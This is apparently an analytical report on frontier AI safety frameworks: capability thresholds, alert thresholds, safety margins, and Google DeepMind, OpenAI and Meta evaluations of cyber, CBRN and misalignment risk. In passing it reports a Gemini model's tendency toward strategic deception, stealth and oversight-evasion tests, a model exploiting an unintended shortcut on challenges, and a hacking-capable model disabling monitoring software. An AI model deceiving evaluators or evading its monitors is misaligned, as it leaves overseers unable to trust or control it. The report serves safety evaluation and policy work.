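That is a sensible choice, but the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. If half of the 421 people had talked to each model, a real rise from 30% to 40% in petition signing would have reached statistical significance less than 60% of the time. Signing a petition in an online study is also very different from the "high stakes contexts" in the threshold's definition.

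### The profile of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind summarised its results in a table with one row per domain. This version adds a column for the alert thresholds:

| Domain | Main result | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and sometimes actionable information, but generally not new or complete enough to help much | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard exercises on single tasks, and 0 of 13 multi-stage attacks | Reached | Not reached |
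| Harmful manipulation | More effective than flashcards, with no significant gain over earlier models | Not reached | Not reached (exploratory) |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 on some tasks, but with a total score far below the alert threshold | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment | Passed 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests | None stated | Not reached (exploratory) |

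The table lists each domain separately, so Gemini 3 Pro's weak stealth did not cancel the cyber alert, and Google DeepMind kept its cyber safeguards in place. In the cyber row, the single-task exercises triggered the alert, and the company concluded from the multi-stage attacks that the model was still below the critical level.

The table doesn't show how many attempts the model needed. Google DeepMind counted a hard exercise as solved if at least one of 75 attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an exercise the model solved 3% of the time would have had about a 90% chance of counting as solved (1 − 0.97⁷⁵ ≈ 0.90). This is a reasonable way to look for a rare ability, but "11 of 12" doesn't mean the model was reliable.

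It also merges results that differ. In the red-teaming exercises, Gemini's nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that wasn't already on the web, whereas its answers on the other three types of weapon lacked detail or correct steps. The CBRN row doesn't show this difference. The cyber row doesn't break down the score by skill, although that was the reason for identifying four skills. In AI research, the company relied largely on a single benchmark to judge two critical levels, one for automating research and one for accelerating it. It left out two of the benchmark's seven tasks because they required internet access.

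The table also omits findings about the model's tendencies, which the company discusses elsewhere in the report. These include the increase in manipulative cues and outside testers' finding that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances.

Most of the table's verdicts no longer describe Google DeepMind's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to the company's summary, quoted in thezvi's October 2026 blog review *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that the model without safeguards was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching a lower, tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

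### Three rules for combining skills

Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results raise the question of how to use scores on separate skills to draw a conclusion about a whole attack. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering capabilities together, as a "constellation of factors", but acknowledges that it is unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold.

Three simple rules for combining skill scores are to average them, take the lowest (the weakest link), or multiply them. Suppose an attack has three steps. Model A succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 40% of the time, and Model B succeeds at each 60% of the time.

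| Rule or situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weakest link | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Product, one try per step | 0.18 | 0.216 |
| Product, three tries per step | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Product, when a person reliably does the third step | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The average suits a threat in which the model saves work for people who could carry out the whole attack themselves. The cost formula for cyberattacks is a weighted average. If the three steps took 60%, 30% and 10% of the cost, and each success rate were the proportion of a step that the model could automate, Model A would save 73% of the cost and Model B 60%. The average is the wrong rule when a single failure ends the attack, because even excellent reconnaissance doesn't help an attacker who can't get in.

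The weakest-link rule suits a threat that needs several abilities at once, as in the argument about stealth and situational awareness. But that argument, like Irregular's method, sets a different minimum for each ability, so the lowest score alone isn't enough. The rule goes wrong for long attacks because it ignores the number of steps. If an attack had ten steps and Model B had a 0.6 chance of completing each in one try, its weakest link would still be 0.6, but its chance of completing all ten would be 0.6%.

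The product is the chance that a model working alone completes every step, if it gets one try at each and the steps succeed or fail independently. Real attacks often meet neither condition. With three independent tries per step, Model A's chance rises from 18% to 69%. Successes may also occur together, for example because a badly defended target is easy at every step. In the extreme case, the chance of completing the attack equals the success rate of the weakest step, which is 40% for Model A and 60% for Model B. Without further tries or outside help, the true chance can't be higher than that.

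Human help with one step can change which model is more dangerous. Working alone, Model A is less likely than Model B to complete the attack because it often fails at the third step. If a criminal can already do that step reliably, Model A becomes the more dangerous assistant, with a 45% chance of completing the other two steps against Model B's 36%. A developer who declared Model A safe because of its weak third step would have produced a false negative.

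Gekker and colleagues match the scoring method to the threat. All-or-nothing scoring of the whole task fits a model that acts by itself, while an average over sub-tasks may fit a model that helps attackers with particular steps. But that average can mislead unless the tester knows which steps the attackers can't do alone. A score for each step, alongside a description of the attackers' existing skills, is more informative.

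Testers can avoid some of these assumptions by running the whole sequence. Google DeepMind does this with multi-stage attacks for a model acting alone. For a model that assists people, testers can run a controlled trial, as in the Frontier Model Forum's example, where novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack.

Testing the whole sequence can produce very different results from testing its parts. A model that gets through each of four stages 30% of the time would complete all four in only 0.8% of attempts. But a final score of zero doesn't show whether a model failed at the first stage or just before the end, so it helps to record how far each attempt got. This is one use of the checkpoints that Gekker and colleagues recommend.

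### Abilities that affect several domains

Several domains in a profile rely on agency, a general ability to pursue a goal through many steps with tools, though listing them in separate rows can make them look independent. When Rodriguez and colleagues examined why Gemini 2.0 Flash failed at hacking exercises, they found that it used wrong command options, invented parameters, and repeatedly tried small variations on a failed approach. A model that stopped making these mistakes would get better at hacking without learning anything new about security. It would probably also get better at running AI experiments and at sabotaging them.

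Small gains in agency can greatly improve a model's performance on long tasks. If its success rate per step rises from 60% to 80%, its chance of completing four independent steps rises from 13% to 41%, and its chance of completing eight rises from 2% to 17%. A developer could therefore see several domains approach their thresholds at once, after a period of little progress on any of the long tests.

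The evidence that capabilities in different domains rise together is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro was much better at hacking than its predecessors and somewhat better at AI research, but it showed no significant gain in manipulative efficacy and no consistent gain in stealth or situational awareness. Gemini 4 Argon approached thresholds for cyberattacks, biology and stealth in the same assessment, which could be due to a shared cause or to Google DeepMind improving those abilities separately.

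Skills in one domain can also supply a missing step in another. A persuasive model can help a hacker trick an employee, and a model skilled at hacking may be better able to disable the software that monitors it. Google DeepMind's threat models for AI research include one such link, in which a model could make it easier for malicious actors to develop their own dangerous AI capabilities.

Tests that stay within one domain can miss these links. Phishing is one of Google DeepMind's seven types of cyberattack, but its four cyber skills don't include deceiving people. Its manipulation study measured opinions, petitions and donations. Neither the skills nor the study shows whether an employee would open a malicious attachment. The Frontier Model Forum includes that kind of test in the cyber domain.

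Google DeepMind now assesses some of these abilities together. The loss-of-control section of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) covers AI research, stealth and situational awareness, and gives an overall risk assessment as well as separate results. An overall judgement can account for interactions that no single score captures, but outsiders will find it harder to check. thezvi argues that such judgements work only in a company with a strong safety culture that follows the spirit of its rules, and fail completely in one that just wants to look safe.

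## Defining and justifying a critical threshold

Even with an estimate of what attackers could do with a model, someone still has to decide how much is too much. That limit can be expressed as a level of harm or as a capability. A risk threshold is the most added harm people are willing to tolerate, for example one extra successful attack every ten years. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a known biological weapon.

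In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that developers should use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled because they directly limit the risk itself. Their example is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a rule stays meaningful when defences improve, whereas a fixed level of hacking skill becomes less dangerous. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define the acceptable risk, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions about a model. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to define the acceptable risk, which seems right because a company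 that profits from a release is badly placed to decide how much danger the public should accept.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. An OECD article, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cites this figure but warns against the analogy with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that aviation regulators have accident data and well-understood types of failure to work from, while AI has little history and may fail in new ways.

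The Forum also discusses thresholds based on the computing power used in training. These are easy to apply but only loosely related to danger, because smaller models can be harmful and larger ones harmless. The Forum suggests using them at most as a first filter. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses one this way, classifying a model as "frontier" if it is new or substantially modified and was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or if it is likely to be unusually capable in a dangerous field.

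### Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerable risk

Suppose groups attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year, and 1% of attempts succeed without AI. That is 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. Suppose also that society will tolerate at most 0.1 extra successes a year because of a model. If N is the number of attempts, p₀ the success rate without the model and T the tolerance, the highest acceptable success rate with the model is:

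p* = p₀ + T/N

With 20 attempts a year, the limit is 1% + 0.1/20 = 1.5%, or 1.5 times the attackers' success rate without the model. With 5 attempts a year, the same tolerance gives a limit of 3%, or three times that rate.

The number of attempts is hard to know, since many never come to light. A developer who considers 5 and 20 attempts a year equally likely can find the correct threshold, 1.8%, by putting the average, 12.5, into the formula. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives 2.25%, which is too lenient because a success rate 1.25 points above the baseline would produce about 0.16 extra successes a year on average, which is over the limit. A small chance of very many attempts lowers the correct threshold further. If the developer also allows a 10% chance of 100 attempts a year, the average rises to 21.25 and the threshold falls to about 1.47%.

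The formula assumes that a model doesn't encourage more people to try. If attempts rose from 20 to 30 a year with no change in the success rate, expected successes would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, using up the tolerance. At 40 attempts, the success rate would have to fall to 0.75%, below what attackers achieve without AI, to stay within the tolerance. A threshold based only on how much a model helps each attacker would not account for these extra attempts.

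The threshold also depends on how many people each attack would kill. Tolerating 0.1 extra attacks a year, each killing 1,000 people, means tolerating 100 expected deaths a year. If each attack killed 10,000 people, keeping to 100 expected deaths would mean tolerating only 0.01 extra attacks a year, and the threshold for 20 attempts would be 1.05%.

Even if everyone agreed on these numbers, a developer could hardly test for them directly. A trial would need roughly 7,700 people in each group to distinguish a 1.5% success rate from a 1% rate, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 3% from 1% would still take about 770 per group. The laboratory study that CSIS described had 153 participants in total, and researchers cannot ask participants to carry out a real attack. The derivation is still useful because it requires a developer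 to state assumptions that outsiders can dispute, but the threshold that testers apply has to describe skills.

### Which harms get a threshold

Google DeepMind and Meta both start from severe harms and work back to the capabilities that could cause them. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could produce them, and lists the capabilities each scenario requires. It argues that outcomes are a more stable basis for a threshold than capabilities, which change with the technology.

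Developers still disagree about which harms to include. Meta requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It deals with gradual harms elsewhere. Google DeepMind has an exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation, although it acknowledges that such harm would develop more slowly. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its CBRN level, while Meta leaves them for further research because the main obstacle for attackers seeking nuclear weapons is getting the material, which a model can't supply.

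These choices can matter more than the exact position of a threshold, because a developer can't find that a model has crossed a threshold it never set.

### How the companies word their thresholds

A complete definition would state who gets help, how much, compared with what, and how bad the result could be. The table compares definitions from three companies.

| Threshold | Who gets help | How much | Compared with | Scale of harm |
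|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, CBRN level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm | No generative AI | Severe |
| Google DeepMind, cyber level 1 | Not specified | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | No generative AI | Severe |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | People with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
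| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Not specified | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Not specified | As above |
| Meta, High, chemistry and biology | Low-skilled to highly skilled groups, depending on the scenario | "Substantially contribute" | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible |
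| Meta, High, cyber | Varies by scenario | Significantly lower cost or time | No frontier AI | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |

Google DeepMind's wording, in version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026), comes closest to a risk threshold. "Expected harm" is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which is what the derivation above calculates. But the definition gives no value for the tolerance. Taken literally, any increase in expected harm at a severe scale would count, so the company must decide in each case how large an increase has to be.

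OpenAI's Critical level for cyber describes what the model can do by itself. This makes the level easier to test, because testers don't have to imagine an attacker and estimate how much the model helps. But it is also a less direct measure of harm, since a model could reach the level while defenders use the same ability to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

In Anthropic's 2026 policy, the CB-1 threshold covers significantly helping people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers helping with novel weapons that could do far more damage. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its High and Critical thresholds in this field. Meta uses the labels CB 1, CB 2 and CB 3 for the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, so "CB-2" means different things at Anthropic and Meta.

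OpenAI and Meta also use "High" and "Critical" differently. OpenAI separates the two levels by the kind of harm a model makes possible, whereas Meta separates them largely by when the danger arises. Meta rates a model High if its deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It rates a model Critical if further development alone could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk enough in the planned setting. A model's level at Meta can therefore depend on the available safeguards as well as on its abilities. Meta calls its levels "risk thresholds", but they aren't risk thresholds in Koessler and colleagues' sense because they don't set a limit on the probability or amount of harm.

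### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI, and five successive models each raise this rate by 0.4 percentage points. If the rule allows an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points over the previous model, all five pass, even though the fifth triples the original success rate. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 (used by OpenAI) or a world without generative AI (used by Google DeepMind), prevents this drift.

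Meta's framework is inconsistent on this point. Its scenarios compare the model with what attackers could do without frontier AI, but its glossary defines an uplift study as one in which the control group may use existing AI models. Such a study would measure only the improvement over those models. In the example above, it would find an uplift of 0.4 points for the fifth model, while the baseline used in the scenarios would give the full 2 points.

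A fixed baseline of 2021 conditions gets harder to recreate each year, because few people now work without AI and many search engines include AI-written answers. Testers can compare the model with both this baseline and one that includes existing AI tools, which shows the total effect of AI as well as the new model's own contribution.

### From a definition to a test result

Meta's cyber threshold shows how a developer turns a written description into a score, because the framework gives the steps. One outcome in the framework is a cheaper or easier attack that causes mass casualties or large financial losses. The corresponding scenario is a break-in at an organisation with typical security, and the enabling capabilities include planning and carrying out an intrusion without setting off alarms.

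Meta first tests models on simple capture-the-flag challenges, which involve one target and few defences. It measures pass@10, the probability that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. A model that scores below 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower" risk. If a model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and doesn't deploy it in that setting until it has completed harder tests.

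Requiring only one success in ten attempts at each challenge suits a first screen. Under this rule, a model could reach 75% on equally hard challenges with a success rate of about 13% per attempt (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

The harder tests include breaking into realistic networks with several computers and standard defences. Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm a High rating. In one, the model completes at least one corporate-scale network challenge from start to finish without triggering an alert, again with ten attempts. In the other, an agent built on the model demonstrates a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software.

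Even this comparatively detailed rule is open to dispute. Meta describes the standard as "reliable and consistent success", yet a single success in ten attempts would satisfy the first example. The result also depends on how many networks the testers include, so two teams could follow the same rule and reach different ratings. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on one network, but a 64% chance across five networks with ten attempts on each.

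A threshold for automated AI research is harder to turn into a score. One of Google DeepMind's levels applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", substantially speeding up progress compared with historical rates. Meta describes the acceleration in almost the same words and proposes a way to measure it. Models would have to saturate at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' release. Testers can count saturated benchmarks, but the result depends on how hard people make new ones. Because both companies look for an acceleration that has already happened, their thresholds may give no advance warning of it.

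Google DeepMind's higher level for AI research is more concrete. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Testers could compare the model with identifiable people and a known budget, in principle before it had changed the pace of AI progress.

### What makes a threshold usable

These examples suggest that, at a minimum, two competent teams given the same evidence should usually agree on whether a model has reached the threshold. For them to agree, the definition must identify the attacker, baseline and harm, and the test plan must set the tasks, number of attempts and passing score. The tasks should test the bottlenecks in an attack, as Gekker and colleagues advise.

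Developers also have to set the threshold before they see the results, because otherwise they can always set it above the model's score. The Forum argues that predefined thresholds make developers accountable, and that without them decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc.

Finally, crossing a threshold has to change what the developer does. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each critical level and explains its choice, so readers can assess the reasoning. For cyber, it recommends moderately strong protection of the model's weights because automated defences could counter some of the harm from a stolen model and stricter security would slow innovation.

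OpenAI's 2025 framework was weaker in this respect. A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to models at the Critical level. It also expressed moderate concern about the thresholds themselves, especially for cyber. The first objection proved important when OpenAI had to decide on safeguards for Astra after it already had the model.

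### Vague words and missing numbers

A December 2025 review that scored companies' safety frameworks faulted them for lacking quantified indicators. The definitions in the table support this criticism. They use "significant", "meaningful" and "severe", which let a developer decide afterwards what the words meant. Defining such terms in other words may not help. Meta explains that a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a "material factor" in it, which leaves open what counts as "material".

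Defenders can reply that nobody knows enough to justify a precise number. As the derivation showed, reasonable estimates of the number of attempts can differ enough to double the acceptable success rate. The Forum similarly argues in favour of capability thresholds on the grounds that they can guide decisions even while risk estimates remain uncertain.

This is a good reason to leave the risk unquantified, but not the test, because a developer can set a passing score without knowing the exact risk it represents. Meta's second framework, published four months after the review, shows that this is possible for cyber. For chemistry and biology, however, it refers to scores high enough to remove attackers' bottlenecks, such as expert-level scores, without giving a figure for the capability threshold.

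Stating a standard in numbers doesn't make it strict either. For models above its lowest risk level, Meta's illustrative standard for safeguards against biological misuse calls for safe responses to at least 80% of dangerous requests in one test, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods to get around the safeguards. The second figure would allow up to 60% of those attacks to succeed, but stating it lets critics see and challenge that weakness.

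### Changing the definitions

Models are now close to thresholds that once seemed far off, and developers have begun to rewrite those thresholds. Critics suspect that developers move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Developers reply that they wrote the early versions with little evidence and would be wrong to keep definitions they no longer believe in.

Meta's change log records both a lower threshold and weaker consequences for reaching it. In the first version of the framework, from February 2025, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In the second, from April 2026, the test is whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. This is a lower bar, so more models should count as dangerous. The required response to a Critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy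 with mitigations".

That exchange may be sensible if the safeguards work. If finding a capability always means stopping, a developer has a strong incentive not to find it. But Meta promises to publish a justification with each change and record it in the log, and the log lists these changes without reasons. Readers can't tell whether Meta had new evidence about safeguards or found the old commitments too burdensome.

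Google DeepMind also changed how it treats stealth and situational awareness. In 2025 it tested Gemini 3 Pro against an exploratory critical level for these abilities, but version 3.1 of its framework gives them only a lower, tracked level. A model reaches the new level if it can get around basic oversight, so this level should apply earlier than one that requires the stealth of the best humans. In this case the change looks more cautious, although a tracked level comes with less demanding safeguards.

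OpenAI's revision, announced in August, is the most closely connected to a model's results. It came as models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a framework that mostly dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach when it published a companion document on its legal duties. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety measures weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

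A company can check whether a revised threshold is justified by assessing the same model under the old and new definitions and publishing both verdicts. This is a better check than the timing of the revision or the motive for it, neither of which is decisive. If the new definition would have required fewer safeguards for a model the company was about to release, the company should have to explain why.

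### When a rival's model is equally capable

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model. When Google DeepMind assesses a release's remaining risk, it considers whether other public models have the same capabilities and weaker protection. If they do, it expects its own release to add little risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if this matches the protection of comparable models. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It commits to first confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, checking that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

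The argument for these clauses is that strict limits burden legitimate users but achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model. Google DeepMind adds that some of its protections would benefit society only if the whole industry adopted them.

However, every company can use this argument at once. In the earlier example of 20 attempts a year and a 1% baseline success rate, a model that raises the rate to 3% causes 0.4 extra attacks a year, four times the tolerance. If a second company then releases an equally capable model, attackers gain almost nothing, so that company can call its added risk negligible. The first company can now say the same about its own model, because attackers could still use the second if the first were withdrawn. Both companies can therefore report almost no added risk even though the combined risk from their models is still four times the tolerance.

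Google DeepMind's framework limits the damage in one respect by using a world without generative AI as its baseline for misuse. A rival's release therefore changes what the company has to do about a model, but not whether the model has reached the critical level. The public can still learn that the capability exists, as long as the company reports the finding separately from its decision about safeguards. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment serves the same purpose.

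Shared thresholds would address the problem more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a defined milestone (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the approach in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that common standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground to less cautious ones.

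The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower values mean better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's disclosed figures for the logarithm of perplexity: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for models with what the company calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

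This uncertainty is the best reason to consider such a limit, because a threshold for a specific skill can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. But perplexity can't replace the other thresholds because, as with any single index of capability, two models with equal scores can differ in a particular dangerous skill. Pachocki and OpenAI both propose using it alongside other evaluations. International Business Times, citing Reuters, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Companies would also have to calculate perplexity on the same text and in the same way for their figures to be comparable.

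## Alert thresholds and the safety margin

A developer that tests only for the critical threshold may find out that a model has passed it when people are already using the model. An alert threshold is meant to prevent this. If a model stays below it, nothing the developer builds before the next assessment should be able to reach the critical threshold. Google DeepMind describes its strategy this way in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and calls the gap between the two thresholds a "safety buffer". The company has used alert thresholds since at least its February 2025 framework.

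The promise is about models that don't exist yet, so it depends on a forecast. A developer has to decide how far below the critical threshold to set the alert threshold.

### Calculating the margin

Several things can go wrong between two assessments. Models improve, users find better ways to draw out the abilities of existing models, and the last assessment may have understated what the model could do. If each of these multiplies the model's apparent ability by some factor, then:

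margin = 2^(t/d) × e × m

alert threshold = critical threshold / margin

Here t is the time between assessments, d is the time capability takes to double, e is the expected gain from better elicitation, and m is the allowance for measurement error.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any developer. Suppose capability is measured by the length of task that a model completes half the time, and this length doubles every four months. If the developer assesses its models every six months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.83, between assessments. Multiplying this by 1.5 for elicitation and 2 for error gives a safety margin of about 8.5. If the critical threshold is at 16-hour tasks, the alert threshold has to be at about 1.9 hours to catch a model before it becomes critical.

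| Time between assessments | Growth in that time | Margin | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.0 | 24 | 40 minutes |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8.5 | 1.9 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.2 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 hours |
| Constant testing | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 hours |

More frequent assessment greatly reduces the safety margin needed at first, but even constant testing would leave a margin of 3, because it doesn't fix weak elicitation or inaccurate tests.

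The margin also depends heavily on the pace of progress. If capability doubled every three months instead of four, assessments every six months would need a margin of 12 and an alert at 1.3 hours. The developer could instead keep the alert at 1.9 hours and assess its models every four and a half months. Google DeepMind's framework allows for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

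The formula leaves out the time needed to respond. An alert that goes off just before a model becomes dangerous helps little if the safeguards take two months to build. Adding those two months to the six between assessments raises the margin to 12 and lowers the alert to 1.3 hours. Google DeepMind's definition of an alert threshold covers only the time until the next assessment. Its framework also says the company may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level that requires them, which makes the missing response time more of a concern.

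On the other hand, multiplying the factors assumes that all the errors occur at once. If the tests are accurate and nobody finds better elicitation, capability has to double just over three times to get from 1.9 hours to 16, which takes about a year. The developer would spend that year on alert without having a dangerous model, doing extra testing and perhaps imposing restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary.

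The scale also refers to tasks a model completes half the time, but an attacker may need only one success. Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. A model at the 1.9-hour alert threshold would then complete a 16-hour task in about 11% of attempts and have a 67% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Defining the critical threshold by a lower success rate, to account for attackers who can keep trying, would move both thresholds down.

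Progress is also less steady than the formula assumes. Google DeepMind published results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The average score on its AI research benchmark, where 1 is the score of a human-written solution, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. Over the same period, the success rate on three situational awareness tests, including "Max Tokens", rose to almost 100%, although no earlier model had solved them consistently. An average rate of progress would describe the first change fairly well but miss the second. Part of the jump may come from the test design, since a modest gain in ability can turn occasional success on a single task into near certainty. Even so, a developer whose alert depends on a few such tasks could go from no warning to a full alarm in one release.

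The AI research result also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a margin. A score of 1.27 was still below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, so the company had evidently set the threshold well above the human reference score on this benchmark. That may be reasonable, because the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what researchers do. The company described the score as "substantially below" the threshold in November, but only as below it in February. Readers can guess that the gap had narrowed, but they can't calculate how much was left without knowing the threshold score.

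### How late a warning can come

The detection lag is the time between a model crossing a threshold and its developer finding out. Bova, Di Stefano and Han studied it in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of how testing tracks danger over time. They assume that companies or governments may tie their policies to a threshold of danger but can only estimate the danger from tests. In their simulations, these estimates can be biased, and testers can be slow to notice that a model has crossed the threshold. They attribute both failures to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between developers. Because the simulations use assumed inputs, they can show how delays arise but not how many months behind any real developer is.

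A much simpler calculation gives a sense of the size of the delay. Suppose models cross the threshold at random times, and each later assessment has the same chance q of noticing. The average lag is then:

lag = t × (1/q − 1/2)

With perfect tests every six months, the average lag between crossing a threshold and detecting it is three months, since a crossing happens on average halfway between two assessments. If each assessment has only a 70% chance of detecting the crossing, the average lag rises to 5.6 months. At the four-month doubling time, capability would grow by a factor of 2.6 in that period. Assessing every three months with the same tests would cut the average lag to 2.8 months.

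This is another reason to want a wide margin. In the earlier example, a model line that crosses the 1.9-hour alert just after an assessment reaches the critical threshold about 12.3 months later. The developer has two chances to notice, and a 9% chance of missing both (0.3 × 0.3). With quarterly assessments and the alert at 3.2 hours, the margin is narrower and the model line crosses it in 9.3 months, but the developer has three chances to notice, which cuts the chance of missing all three to about 3%.

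Both percentages assume that each miss is independent of the last. If an assessment misses the crossing because the testers have poor tools, the next one may well miss it for the same reason. In the worst case, extra assessments add nothing and the risk stays at 30%. Repeating a test therefore protects less than improving it, at least when nobody has looked into why it might fail.

### Google's cyber alert over five models

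Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is the best public example of a long-running alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro set it off first, and the company has since published verdicts on several stronger models:

| Model | Published cyber result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 6 of 12 hard challenges, the figure given for the 2.5 models | Alert reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 multi-stage attacks | Alert reached, critical level not reached |
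| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro; no counts in the model card | Alert reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | No counts in the model card | Alert reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | "Significant step up in capability" across the safety domains | Cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the critical level |

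The increase from 6 to 11 solved challenges includes two on which Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind's experts studied the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them. Counting them was the cautious choice, and even without them, the increase from 6 to 9 would still have been large.

The position of the alert threshold is less clear. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold, but also says that the rise to 11 of 12 took Gemini 3 Pro above it. The company updated its framework between the two assessments and did not publish an alert score for either. The threshold may have been 6 or lower all along, or the update may have raised it.

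Because earlier models had set off the alert, the company tested Gemini 3.1 Pro more heavily in this domain, both with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think once the testers accounted for the cost of the extra computation. Even with large amounts of computation, the results didn't suggest a higher capability. For the elicitation factor in the margin, this suggests that an attacker would gain little from extra reasoning computation, but it doesn't show the same for better tools or further training.

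Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the August model card, covers the verdict on the next model in the table in one sentence. Flash is the company's cheaper line of models, so a capability that had triggered an alert in the previous year's leading model was now available at a lower price. This matters because the threshold concerns how much a model reduces the cost of an attack.

The summary of Google DeepMind's October report that thezvi quotes describes Gemini 4 Argon as "approaching" the critical level, without placing it below that level as the verdicts on the previous three models had. This change in wording adds information to the alert, which already means that the critical level may be near. The company says that it introduced new safeguards in response and developed a platform for monitoring AI agents.

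At least eleven months passed between the alert for Gemini 3 Pro and the report on Argon. By that measure, the alert worked, because it gave Google DeepMind most of a year to prepare. It was less useful for predicting when in that year the danger would arrive.

### When every new model sets off the alert

An alert is informative only if some models don't trigger it. Once every new model does, whether or not it is close to the critical threshold, another alert gives no reason to think the danger has grown. The buffer no longer helps either, because once a model has reached the alert threshold, the developer can't assume that the next one will be safe and has to compare every significant new model directly with the critical threshold.

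A permanent alert still has practical effects. Google DeepMind, for example, did extra tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept its cyber safeguards. Those precautions are sensible, but a standing rule requiring them would have achieved the same thing.

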